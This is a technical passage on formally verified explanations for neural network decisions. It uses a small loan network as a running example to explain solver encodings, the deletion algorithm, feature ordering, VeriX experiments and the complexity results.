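| recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

The largest reduction for a binarized network was from 17 features to 2. Contrastive sets grew, as expected from the theory. For the binarized network on the adult data, the average size of the smallest contrastive set rose from 1.40 to 2.15 features. The average time to compute an explanation for a binarized network fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds.

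The rules also change the verdict on heuristic explainers. Yu and colleagues checked whether explanations from LIME, SHAP and Anchors were sufficient, taking the features whose weights supported the decision as the LIME or SHAP explanation. On binarized networks, the share that passed was:

| Explainer | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchors | 6.6% | 70.1% |

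So most of the failures of SHAP and Anchors came from counterexamples that the learned rules exclude. If the rules are right, tests over the whole feature space have overstated how often these methods fail in practice, but the new figures understate it if the rules are wrong.

### When a rule is wrong

The rules were about 99% accurate on average on data held out from the rule search. However, the definition of sufficiency treats φ as having no exceptions, so the proof does not cover an applicant who breaks a rule.

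Suppose an applicant has top income, no repayment record and the lowest postcode score. The network refuses them, even though "Income = 1" was supposed to guarantee approval. The guarantee still holds for every applicant who obeys the rule, but it can miss high earners in poor neighbourhoods, who may be the people an auditor most wants to protect. The program learned the rule because such applicants are rare in the data.

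Errors can also accumulate across rules. The search produced an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. If each rule failed for 1% of new inputs, between 1% and 100% of those inputs would break at least one rule, depending on how much the failures overlap. An explanation may depend on only a few of the rules, so it is worth listing those rules for someone to check.

A different failure occurs when the input being explained itself breaks a rule. Take an applicant at (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), whose postcode score is below their income. Here h1 = 0 and s = −0.1, so the network refuses the loan. If we fix income at 0.5 and postcode score at 0.4, no value of the repayment record satisfies x3 ≥ x1. The verifier has no inputs to search, so it finds no counterexample and returns UNSAT. {x1, x3} therefore passes as a minimal explanation of the refusal, even though the same applicant with a perfect repayment record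 would have s = 0.4 and get the loan. It would also pass as an explanation of an approval.

Not every set becomes sufficient in this way. If only income is fixed, at 0.5, the postcode score can still rise to 1. The resulting input obeys the rule and is approved, so {x1} is correctly judged insufficient. The guarantee is empty only for sets whose fixed values contradict the rules. When the original input breaks the rules, the full set of features is always one of these, because that input is its only completion.

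The remedy is to check first that v obeys φ. If it does, v is always among the inputs the verifier searches, so a proof can't succeed merely because there were no inputs to search. Gorji and Rubin, Yu and colleagues, and Cooper and Amgoud all assume in their theorems that v obeys φ. When the rules are learned, someone has to check each new input and, if it violates any rules, either explain it without those rules or give no explanation.

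Rules that follow from the encoding or definitions, such as one-hot constraints, seem safe to include by default. A learned rule like x3 ≥ x1 deserves more suspicion, especially if an applicant or attacker could deliberately break it.

### Detectors and generative models

Nobody can write a formal rule for what makes an image look like a digit, so Amir and colleagues replace the constraint φ with a second model, a detector π that returns 1 for inputs it classifies as realistic. The definition of sufficiency is otherwise the same.

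Using a detector to exclude unrealistic inputs can make explanation much harder. A program can find a minimal explanation for a decision tree in polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that the task becomes NP-hard when the detector is a neural network. Finding the smallest input change that alters the tree's decision also goes from polynomial time to NP-complete. More generally, they show that under mild conditions, explaining a model together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector alone, and the detector may be more complicated than the model.

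Adding the detector does not change the worst-case complexity class for neural networks, because the network and detector can be combined into a single larger network whose explanations match those of the original under π. In practice, the verifier still has to analyse this larger network. Two perceptrons, which are linear classifiers, cannot be combined into a single perceptron in this way unless P = NP.

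If the detector accepts noise as realistic, the explanation may be longer than necessary, but it remains correct. Rejecting a real image is more serious, because the guarantee then does not cover that image. Accepting noise is likely to be a common problem, since a verifier searches for the worst case, which can lie in any region where the detector is wrong.

In its review of earlier work, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists two forms of background knowledge, written constraints and rules extracted from data. A generative model is another option. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a few numbers and has a decoder that turns such numbers back into an image. The paper joins the decoder to the controller and verifies the combined network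 over a region of the compressed space, so the verifier considers only images the decoder can produce.

That work verifies controllers and does not compute explanations. Using the method for explanations would require the decoder's output to match v on every fixed pixel. Decoders reproduce images only approximately, so there may be no exact match, in which case the proof would be empty for the reason given above. The user could allow the fixed pixels a small tolerance, or explain the decoder's reconstruction of v instead. The guarantee would still not cover real images that the decoder can't produce.

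### Requiring only that most completions agree

Instead of excluding unlikely inputs, a user can keep them in the domain and tolerate a few counterexamples. A set S is a probabilistic explanation at threshold τ if

Pr over x of [ N(x) = N(v), given xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S ] ≥ τ

and S meets a minimality condition. The inequality is the one that defines an anchor, but here the aim is to compute the probability exactly. At τ = 1, with finitely many equally likely inputs, it reduces to ordinary sufficiency.

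*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a small decision tree where the ordinary explanation needs two features. One of them alone preserves the decision for 15 of the 16 possible completions, so it is enough at τ = 0.93. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that probabilistic explanations can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest sufficient set.

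When the free features are independent and uniform, an applicant with top income gets the loan 87.5% of the time, as in the example about anchors. At τ = 0.85, {x1}, {x2} and {x3} are therefore all minimal for the applicant at (1, 1, 1). Under other distributions, the probability for top income could be anything from 0, if the other two features were always below 0.25, to 1, if x3 ≥ x1 always held.

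Izza and colleagues assume that features are independent and uniformly distributed. This is hard to justify for images, because nearly all completions with uniformly random pixels are noise, and a probability of 0.95 over noise is little evidence about real images. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* allows any distribution in its definition, but someone still has to supply a realistic one. Marques-Silva lists accounting for input distributions as an open research problem and notes that hard constraints can meanwhile be combined with probabilistic explanations.

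Minimality is also less straightforward. Unlike with sufficient sets, adding a feature to a probabilistic explanation can push the probability below τ. Consider an applicant at (1, 0.3, 0.3), who has s = 0.1 and gets the loan. Under the uniform distribution, the relevant probabilities are:

| Fixed features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 0.8 |
| x1, x3 | 0.8 |
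| x2, x3 | 0.1 |
| x1 | 0.875 |

At τ = 0.85, an algorithm that starts with all three features cannot remove any of them, since each removal brings the probability below the threshold. Yet income alone meets the threshold. Fixing the repayment record at 0.3 lowers the probability because 0.3 is worse than most of the values the record could take.

Izza and colleagues call a set of features locally minimal if removing any single feature would disqualify it. The full set here is locally minimal, even though one of its proper subsets qualifies. In their experiments, locally minimal sets usually had no smaller qualifying subset. They also found that a program can compute locally minimal sets in polynomial time for decision trees. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2024) proposes more efficient algorithms for finding such sets and describes the results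 as high-quality approximations.

Neural networks are harder. For classifiers written as Boolean circuits, deciding whether a probabilistic explanation of at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each set. To establish a probability of 0.95, a verifier would have to measure how much of the domain the counterexamples occupy, not just check whether any exist.

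## Writing the solver query

To test whether a set S is sufficient, a solver searches for a counterexample. It needs the conditions on that counterexample as a list of constraints, which has four parts:

- each fixed feature equals its value in v;
- each free feature lies between the bounds set by the domain;
- the network's equations connect the inputs to the output;
- the decision differs from N(v).

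If no input meets all four, the solver returns UNSAT and S is sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues write the list as C ∧ F ∧ ¬E, where C contains the fixed values, F describes the network and E is the original decision.

A distance limit in the l∞ norm only changes the bounds on the free features. A limit in the l1 norm needs an extra variable dᵢ for each free feature, with −dᵢ ≤ xᵢ − vᵢ ≤ dᵢ, and the sum of the dᵢ may not exceed ε. A rule about which inputs are possible, such as x3 ≥ x1, adds one more inequality to the query.

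### A ReLU as two cases

Everything listed so far is linear, and so are the network's weighted sums, but a ReLU is not. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers accept linear constraints over variables, some of them restricted to whole numbers. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, use one whole-number variable per ReLU to construct adversarial examples. Ignatiev and colleagues adopted this encoding for explanations.

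Let a be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU and h its output. The constraints are

a = h − t

h ≥ 0, t ≥ 0, z ∈ {0, 1}

z = 1 → h ≤ 0

z = 0 → t ≤ 0

If z = 1, then h = 0 and a = −t, so the unit is off. If z = 0, then t = 0 and h = a, so it is on. The last two lines are indicator constraints, which apply only when z has the stated value.

Without them, h and t could grow together. Take an applicant at (0, 0, 0), whom the loan network refuses with s = −0.5. The first unit has a = −1, so the correct values are h = 0 and t = 1. But h = 1 and t = 2 also satisfy a = h − t. The solver could then report s = 0.5, an approval, even with all three features fixed.

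### Indicator constraints and big-M

The two cases can also be written as ordinary inequalities with a large constant M:

h ≤ M(1 − z)

t ≤ Mz

M must be at least the largest absolute value that a can take. For the first unit of the loan network, a = x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is enough.

An M that is too small can produce a false proof. Suppose we test whether the postcode score alone is sufficient to explain the refusal at (0, 0, 0). An approval then requires h1 above 0.5, which the constraints rule out when M = 0.5. The solver therefore returns UNSAT, even though the network approves the applicant at (1, 1, 0).

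An M that is too large is safe but slows the solver. A MILP solver first lets z take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear problem, and splits into the cases z = 0 and z = 1 only if that doesn't answer the query. In the relaxed problem, the two inequalities add up to h + t ≤ M, which gives h ≤ (a + M)/2. For an applicant with x1 + x2 = 1, the true h1 is 0, but the relaxed problem allows values up to 0.5 if M = 1 and up to 50 if M = 100.

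Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints to avoid working out good values of M. Those values are still needed, because, as Fischetti and Jo point out, solvers may convert indicator constraints into big-M inequalities internally, using bounds that can be rather inaccurate. To get better bounds, Fischetti and Jo go through the network layer by layer and solve two small problems for each unit, one to maximize h and one to maximize t.

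In tests on small digit classifiers, with a limit of 300 seconds per adversarial example, the share of problems solved rose from 24% to 98% for a network with 54 hidden units and from 7% to 67% for one with 70. These figures exclude the time spent computing the bounds, but that work is needed only once per network. Bounds that hold for the whole domain also hold when some features are fixed, so the same bounds can be used for every query in an explanation.

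Two quick tests catch many encoding mistakes. The query must be UNSAT when every feature is fixed to its value in v, because the only input left is v itself, which gets the original decision. If the condition on the decision is removed, the query must be SAT for any fixed values, because every input produces some output. This second test can fail on a correct encoding if the query also has rules on the inputs, since those rules can exclude every input with the fixed values.

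### Two queries for the loan network

To test {x3} for the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the full query is

x3 = 1, 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

x1 + x2 − 1 = h1 − t1, h1 ≥ 0, t1 ≥ 0, z1 ∈ {0, 1}

z1 = 1 → h1 ≤ 0

z1 = 0 → t1 ≤ 0

h2 = x3

s = h1 + h2 − 0.5

s ≤ 0

The second unit is always active, so it needs no z. Since h2 = 1, the last two lines require h1 ≤ −0.5, which contradicts h1 ≥ 0. So the query is UNSAT, and the solver doesn't have to try the two values of z1.

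To test {x1}, only the first line changes:

x1 = 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 1

Now x1 + x2 − 1 equals x2, so the first unit is always active too. The remaining constraint is x2 + x3 ≤ 0.5, and the solver may return any point that satisfies it, such as (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0.2, 0.2). At (1, 0, 0) the first unit's weighted sum is exactly 0, so z1 can be either 0 or 1, and the output is the same in both cases.

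### Solvers that accept a ReLU directly

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers work on logical formulas that contain arithmetic. They can take a ReLU as an if-then-else expression, such as "h1 is x1 + x2 − 1 if that is positive, and 0 otherwise". *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) gives this as the precise encoding for explanation queries. General-purpose SMT solvers were slower than a MILP solver in the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues.

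Marabou is an SMT-style solver made for neural networks. It is built on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. Marabou stores h = ReLU(a) as a constraint of its own instead of introducing a z. It finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, looks for ReLU constraints that these values violate, and tries to repair them. When repairs are not enough, it splits a ReLU into its on and off cases.

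*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a preprocessing step that adds auxiliary variables so that a split only changes bounds and adds no equations for simplex to handle. The variable t1 above could serve as one of these, since the unit is on if t1 has an upper bound of 0 and off if h1 does. Preprocessing also computes bounds throughout the network. If these bounds already show that a ReLU is on or off, as with h2, preprocessing replaces it with a linear constraint.

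Fixing a feature also means changing its bounds. The *Marabou Tutorial* shows how to load a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and then call `setLowerBound` and `setUpperBound` on its variables. Setting both bounds to 1 fixes x3, and reducing the lower bound to 0 frees it again. Fischetti and Jo fix inputs in their MILP model the same way.

### Why freeing features makes queries harder

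De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, note that complete verifiers, including those based on MILP and SMT, can be seen as forms of branch-and-bound. The verifier computes a safe lower bound on the margin by which the original decision wins. If that bound is positive, the query is UNSAT. Otherwise the verifier looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the problem in two, typically by assuming that an undecided ReLU is on in one half and off in the other, and repeats the process on each half.

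In the loan network, the first ReLU is always on when income is fixed at 1. When income and repayment record are both free, its weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1, so the unit is undecided and can be on or off. Freeing a feature can only widen the ranges inside the network. In a larger network, many more units become undecided, and k undecided units can produce up to 2ᵏ cases. Wider ranges also make the lower bound on the margin less accurate, so the verifier has to split more often to reach a proof.

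This applies mainly to proofs. A larger domain contains at least as many counterexamples, so a satisfiable query can become easier to solve. Queries tend to be hardest when the worst input is close to the decision boundary, on either side.

### More than two classes

The loan network has one output and two decisions, so a single condition, s ≤ 0, covers every change of decision. A digit classifier has ten outputs. If it assigns class c to v, the decision changes when any of the other nine outputs exceeds the output for c.

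A single query can cover all the rivals, joined by "or", as Kolárik and colleagues do. A MILP solver needs extra variables for this. For example, Fischetti and Jo encode a maximum with one 0-or-1 variable per candidate to mark which is the largest. De Palma and colleagues have the verifier bound the smallest of the nine differences between c and its rivals.

The other option is one query per rival. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in VeriX+, the successor to VeriX. The program starts with the rivals that the network scores highest for the original input. A set passes only if all nine queries return UNSAT, so the program stops at the first query that returns anything else.

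Ordering the rivals cut the average time per explanation by 9% to 36% on six image networks, without changing the explanations. The reduction probably varied because ordering can help only when a test fails, and each pixel that stays in an explanation has usually failed a test. The smallest reduction was on a digit network whose explanations averaged 106 pixels, and the largest was on a network for colour photographs whose explanations averaged 665.

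### Ties, softmax and numerical outputs

VeriX+ searches for an input where c scores strictly less than a rival. An UNSAT answer means that c scores at least as much as the rival, so the two could tie. In the loan network, at ε = 0.5 with no features fixed, the lowest possible score is exactly 0, and the network refuses applicants with that score. A search for s < 0 returns UNSAT and would wrongly certify the empty set as an explanation. The correct condition is s ≤ 0.

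The condition therefore has to follow the network's tie-breaking rule. In an example by Kolárik and colleagues, the first of two classes wins ties. A strict inequality is then correct for explaining the first class, but a tie has to count as a counterexample when explaining the second. When the rule is unknown, it is safest to count every tie as a counterexample. At worst, the explanation then includes an unnecessary feature. The same choice helps with MILP solvers, which do not accept strict inequalities. To explain a refusal, we can search for s ≥ 0 instead of s > 0.

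Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores y₁, …, yₙ into probabilities by dividing each exp(yᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The softmax is hard to encode and usually unnecessary, because it never changes which class ranks first. Ignatiev and colleagues leave it out, as do Kolárik and colleagues. It can't simply be left out if the guarantee concerns the probability itself, for instance that it stays above 90%.

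Regression networks return a number, and varying a free feature nearly always changes it a little. VeriX therefore allows a tolerance δ and requires |N(x) − N(v)| ≤ δ. The negation has two cases, output too high and output too low, which can be separate queries. Suppose we explain the loan applicant's score of 1.5 instead of the approval. With δ = 1, the score must stay at 0.5 or above, and the minimal explanations are {x3} and {x1, x2}, as before. With δ = 0.5, it must stay at 1 or above, and all three features must be fixed. A report of an explanation should therefore state δ as well as ε.

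### Many similar queries

Explaining an image can take hundreds of queries that differ only in which pixels are free, so loading the network and rebuilding the constraints each time is wasteful. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of faster, specialised verifiers but did not test them because they needed a solver that let them add and remove constraints as they went.

Reusing conclusions from earlier queries takes more care. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* records combinations of on and off units that the verifier has shown to be impossible. These remain impossible when the next query is stricter, but may become possible when it is looser, as it is when a feature is freed. In the loan network, the first unit's weighted sum can't be negative while income is fixed at 1, but it can be once income is free. De Palma and colleagues avoid this problem by saving only how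 the verifier divided the earlier query. The verifier starts the new query from the same division but has to prove each part again.

### When the verifier runs out of time

Explanation tools set a time limit for each query. Wu and colleagues allowed 300 seconds for VeriX. If a query times out, the tool usually keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation may not be minimal.

On large networks, this can affect every feature in the explanation. De Palma and colleagues ran this procedure with a 60-second limit on a digit network with about 24,600 ReLUs. Explanations for the first ten test images averaged 248 pixels. The verifier found no counterexamples, so there was no evidence that any of those pixels had to stay.

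One proposal is to list the timeouts separately as "unknown" and leave them free in later queries. This enlarges the search space, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same images, explanations averaged 255 pixels, of which 160 had a counterexample and 94 were unknown. The average time fell from 2,690 to 613 seconds.

De Palma and colleagues regard the pixels with counterexamples as the more important ones, but these counterexamples are weaker evidence than usual because each may also change unknown pixels, which the final explanation holds fixed. Suppose a tool tests the loan network's features in the order x3, x1, x2, and the first query times out. The tool leaves x3 free and then finds the counterexamples (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so it reports income and repayment record as decisive and postcode as unknown. If it had kept x3 fixed, as is usual, both other queries would have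 returned UNSAT and the explanation would have been {x3}.

The two labels show where the verifier failed, but they do not rank the features by importance. A tool that reports them should also give the time limit, since a longer limit could change some features from unknown to free.

### Which verifiers the tools call

Marabou has been the most common choice of solver. VeriX, VeriX+ and *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) all use it, though each could use another verifier instead. The version of VeriX+ in *FAME* takes the solver as a parameter, either Marabou or LiRPA. LiRPA calculates bounds quickly but cannot decide every query.

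De Palma and colleagues use OVAL, a branch-and-bound framework that gets its bounds from α,β-CROWN and can process up to 2,000 subproblems at once on a graphics processor. On smaller networks, it passes some problems to the commercial MILP solver Gurobi. SpEXplAIn, the tool by Kolárik and colleagues, uses an SMT solver. Their survey lists α,β-CROWN, VeriNet, Marabou and MN-BaB as the most widely used neural network verifiers.

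The choice of verifier limits which networks a tool can explain. Fully connected, convolutional and average pooling layers all compute weighted sums (average pooling replaces a group of values with their mean). Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group, can use the encoding of a maximum described above. Smooth activation functions cannot be described exactly with linear pieces. Marabou 2.0 can approximate non-linear constraints with linear ones and refine the approximation as needed, but the tool by De Palma and colleagues accepts only feedforward ReLU networks. The largest network they tried had about 230,000 ReLUs. Although it had been trained to be easy to verify, explaining a digit took more than an hour on average.

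## Extracting one minimal explanation, feature by feature

One solver query tests one set of features. An MNIST image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of pixels, far too many to test. The deletion algorithm finds a minimal explanation with only one query per feature:

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Take the next feature in the traversal order. Ask the verifier for a counterexample in which this feature and all those already free may vary.
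3. If the answer is UNSAT, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it for good.
4. When every feature has had its turn, return the ones that are still fixed.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this algorithm to explain neural networks. Huang and Marques-Silva trace it to older work, including a 1991 method for finding a minimal set of constraints that leaves a linear program with no solution. The problems are closely related because the query for a counterexample has no solution when every feature is fixed, and the algorithm discards each equation xᵢ = vᵢ that it can remove without creating one. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* still used this kind of greedy search as the baseline in 2026.

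Step 2 must also vary the features that are already free. *FAME* points out that two features can each be irrelevant alone and critical together. In the loan network, no single feature is contrastive at (1, 1, 1), but income and postcode score together are.

### Why one pass is enough

The fixed set is sufficient at the start because it contains every feature. The algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier has proved that the remaining fixed features are sufficient, so the final set S is also sufficient.

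To see that S is minimal, take any feature i in S, and let T be the set of features that were fixed just before the algorithm tested i. T contains S, because the set of fixed features never grows from one test to the next. The verifier found a counterexample when i was free, so T \ {i} is not sufficient. Adding features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so S \ {i}, which is contained in T \ {i}, cannot be sufficient either. S is therefore minimal, and a second pass would change nothing.

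The argument holds for any traversal order, but it requires a counterexample for each feature in S, so it doesn't cover features kept after a timeout. It also fails for probabilistic explanations, where adding a feature can break the guarantee, so a feature that could not be removed early in the pass may be removable by the end.

### Two orders, two explanations

For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), with free features ranging from 0 to 1, two orders give these results:

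| Order | Feature tested | Other fixed features | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2, x3 | UNSAT | free |
| | x2 | x3 | UNSAT | free |
| | x3 | none | SAT: (0, 0, 0) | fixed |
| x3, x1, x2 | x3 | x1, x2 | UNSAT | free |
| | x1 | x2 | SAT: (0, 1, 0) | fixed |
| | x2 | x1 | SAT: (1, 0, 0) | fixed |

The first run returns {x3}, and the second returns {x1, x2}. Four of the six possible orders return {x3}. The algorithm leaves postcode out of the explanation only if it tests postcode first.

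The algorithm can produce any minimal explanation if all the features outside that explanation come first in the order. It frees each of them, since the features still fixed include the whole explanation, and then has to keep the rest. The order therefore determines the explanation, even if the person choosing the order doesn't know which one it will be.

The order also affects an explanation's shape. If the algorithm processes an image row by row from the top, it will tend to free the upper rows while the decision is still secure, and most of the pixels it has to keep will be near the bottom.

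### Freeing the least influential features first

Freeing a feature can reduce the margin by which the original decision wins. If the score is a weighted sum and there are two classes, freeing a given feature lowers the worst-case score by the same amount regardless of which other features are free. Starting with the features that lower it least therefore frees as many as possible, which gives a minimum explanation.

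In a neural network, how much freeing a feature lowers the worst-case score depends on which other features are already free. The approval at (1, 1, 1) has a score of 1.5, and freeing any one feature first lowers the worst case to 0.5. If income is freed first, freeing the repayment record lowers it no further, because h1 has already fallen to 0. If the postcode score is freed first, freeing income lowers the worst case by another 1, to −0.5, and the application can be rejected.

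Freeing the least influential features first is still a reasonable rule of thumb. *Towards Formal XAI* describes the ideal case, in which every feature outside the minimum explanation comes first, so the verifier returns UNSAT up to some point and SAT from there on. Real rankings are imperfect, so the results can switch between UNSAT and SAT several times.

VeriX ranks features by a sensitivity score. Wu and colleagues define it as

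sensitivity(i) = f_c(v) − f_c(v′)

where f_c is the network's confidence in its original class c, and v′ is v with feature i replaced by another value. In *deletion*, the new value is 0. In *reversal*, it is the feature's maximum minus its current value, so black becomes white. The traversal order runs from the least sensitive feature to the most sensitive. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the network per feature and no verification.

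Wu and colleagues used deletion for photographs of traffic signs and reversal for MNIST digits. Most background pixels in a digit image are already 0, so deleting them would have no effect. Reversal likewise has no effect on mid-grey pixels.

For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), both versions replace a 1 with a 0, and all three features have a sensitivity of 1, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. For an applicant at (1, 1, 0.9), the sensitivities are 1, 1 and 0.9. The algorithm tests the postcode score first and returns {x1, x2}. But fixing the postcode score at 0.9 keeps s at 0.4 or more, so {x3} would have been enough. The rule leads to the larger explanation here because it measures each feature with the others fixed, and so misses that setting both income and repayment record to 0 lowers s no more than setting either one to 0.

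### Sensitivity order against random order

Wu and colleagues compared this ranking with random orders on MNIST and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign photographs, from which they took the ten most common signs. They used Marabou with a limit of 300 seconds per check. The classifiers were tiny, with 20 ReLU units each, and had accuracies of 92% on digits and 94% on signs. The distance limit ε was 5% for MNIST and 0.5% for GTSRB. The averages were:

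| Order | MNIST size (pixels) | MNIST time (seconds) | GTSRB size (pixels) | GTSRB time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 180.6 | 174.77 | 357.0 | 853.91 |
| Random | 294.2 | 157.47 | 383.5 | 814.18 |

The sensitivity order made explanations 39% smaller on MNIST but only 7% smaller on GTSRB. It took 11% longer on MNIST and 5% longer on GTSRB, probably because the verifier has to search larger domains when more pixels are freed. Wu and colleagues also ran 100 random orders on each of the first ten MNIST test images. The sensitivity order nearly always produced a smaller explanation than the random orders did, often by a wide margin.

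The gain on GTSRB may be small because the ranking ignores ε, a weakness Wu and colleagues noted when they introduced VeriX+. Deletion measures the effect of turning a pixel completely black, but at ε = 0.5% the pixel can barely change. VeriX+ instead ranks pixels by bounds on the network's output when each one varies within ε.

De Palma and colleagues later compared the two rankings using the same algorithm and verifier. On a traffic-sign network with 20 ReLU units, explanations averaged 737 pixels with VeriX's order and 357 with VeriX+'s. On MNIST, the averages were 91 and 72. The researchers describe networks of about this size as small enough for truly minimal explanations. Minimality therefore guarantees little about size, since one minimal explanation can be twice as large as another for the same image.

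One query per feature is also a lot of queries for an image. Huang and Marques-Silva needed only five per decision for their five-input aircraft networks. On MNIST, at ε = 3%, VeriX averaged 161 seconds per explanation for a small fully connected network and 4,957 seconds for a convolutional one. On traffic signs, it took about three and a half hours per image for a convolutional network.

### A counterexample for every feature that stays

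When the algorithm keeps a feature because of a SAT answer, the verifier has usually produced a counterexample. VeriX saves these, so the user gets one for each feature in the explanation without extra computation. By the argument for minimality, the counterexample for feature i agrees with v on every other feature in the final explanation, so it shows how the decision could change if i were left out. In the loan network, the explanation {x1, x2} comes with two applicants whom the network refuses, (0, 1, 0) for income and (1, 0, 0) for repayment record.

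For images, the counterexamples help make sense of pixels that would otherwise look like noise. Wu and colleagues found that explanations of digits often include black background pixels far from any pen stroke. For a handwritten "1", they grouped the pixels in the explanation by the class of each pixel's counterexample. Some pixels ruled out an "8", others a "5" or a "2". The network relies on the absence of ink in those places as well as on the stroke, whereas a person asked to mark the important parts of the image would probably mark only the stroke.

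The pixels in the explanations of traffic signs were mostly inside the sign. For "road work" and "no passing", which have irregular dark shapes on white, the essential pixels were in the white area. According to Wu and colleagues, explanations differed between the datasets partly because the digit classifier was fully connected and the sign classifier was convolutional.

The counterexample for a given pixel usually changes many free pixels too, so it doesn't show that this pixel alone separates a "1" from an "8". It is also just the first one the verifier found, and the network might assign another to a different class. At ε = 5%, a black pixel can only become a very dark grey, so the supposed "8" would still look like a "1" to a person. Wu and colleagues illustrate the idea with digits in which whole strokes appear or vanish, but only as an aid to intuition. The actual counterexamples are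 adversarial examples. They show where small changes can mislead the network, which may have little to do with how an "8" is drawn.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX to the network that uses pictures from a wing camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline. A controller can use this estimate to correct the aircraft's position. Before the network receives a picture, a program crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose and shrinks the rest to 27 by 54 grey pixels. The network's average error on test images was 0.82 metres, but its error was at most 0.2 metres in each of the six examples they show.

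With ε at 5%, the explanations mostly covered the centreline and the outline of a more distant line. Some also included a patch of bare tarmac at the bottom middle of the image. Wu and colleagues had expected the network to use only the painted lines. They suggest that the network also has to detect where the centreline is absent, much as the digit classifier relies on black background.

They conclude that modest disturbances, such as a change in brightness due to the weather, would not compromise taxiing, but the proof doesn't support this. It covers changes to the free pixels while the pixels in the explanation keep their exact values, whereas a change in brightness affects every pixel. Proving that the system can withstand such a change would require a query in which every pixel may vary. For these pictures, that query would fail if it allowed each pixel to vary independently by 5%, because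 each counterexample found for a pixel in the explanation is a picture within that limit for which the estimate moves by more than the tolerance.

### Relying on a guess about importance

Choosing a good order for testing features requires some idea of which ones matter, but the explanation is supposed to reveal that. *FAME* calls this a circular dependency and offers a method that needs no fixed order.

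The circularity does not affect the proof. With a sound and complete verifier, any ranking of the features, even one based on SHAP scores, yields a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. A poor ranking can make that set larger.

The order in which features are tested can still make the explanation misleading, because it determines which of several true explanations the user sees. A lender who wants to keep postcode out of the report on the applicant at (1, 1, 1) only has to test it first, and the proof for {x1, x2} will still be valid. At (1, 1, 0.9), VeriX's ranking would also keep postcode out, without anyone intending it.

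Following a reviewer's suggestion, Wu and colleagues propose size as a rough proxy for which of several explanations to trust, because the smaller explanations in their experiments also looked more sensible. That is a fair reason to prefer one ranking over another for images. But all of the explanations are equally well proved, and looking sensible to a person is weak evidence of what a network relies on. In the loan network, a lender would least like to defend the smaller explanation.

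An auditor who suspects a particular feature can test it by putting it first in the order. If the verifier returns SAT, no set without the feature is sufficient, so the feature belongs to every explanation of the decision. If the verifier returns UNSAT, at least one explanation omits it. The auditor can then run the algorithm again with the feature last, to look for an explanation that includes it. For the loan at (1, 1, 1), these two runs on postcode return {x1, x2} and {x3}, the only minimal explanations. With more features, the second run can miss an explanation that contains the suspect feature, so a result without the feature does not prove that every explanation omits it.

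## Minimal or minimum: what the smallest explanation costs

For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), the deletion algorithm returns {x1, x2} if it tests postcode first, even though {x3} is also an explanation and is half the size. To guarantee the smallest explanation, a program has to rule out every smaller set. An MNIST image has about 307,000 sets of two pixels and 80 million sets of three, so testing them one by one is impractical for all but the shortest explanations.

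### A harder class of problem

Each of the deletion algorithm's verifier calls can be slow, but their number grows only in proportion to the number of features.

For the minimum explanation, complexity theorists study a yes-or-no version of the problem: is there a sufficient set with at most k features? Written out, it asks whether

there is a set S with |S| ≤ k such that, for all x in D: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → N(x) = N(v)

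If a problem is in the class NP, every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check quickly, just as a completed sudoku grid shows that the puzzle has a solution. Here the evidence would be the set S, but checking S means running a verifier, which may take a very long time. Problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An example from chess is whether a player has a move that wins whatever the opponent replies.

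Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that deciding whether an explanation of at most a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks, so it is as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can therefore always find a minimum explanation with a number of verifier calls that is polynomial in the number of features. Their proof uses yes-or-no features and a small, fixed number of layers, so the problem remains hard even for shallow networks.

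They compare networks with two simpler kinds of model:

| Model | Checking a set | Finding a minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Decision tree | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | co-NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

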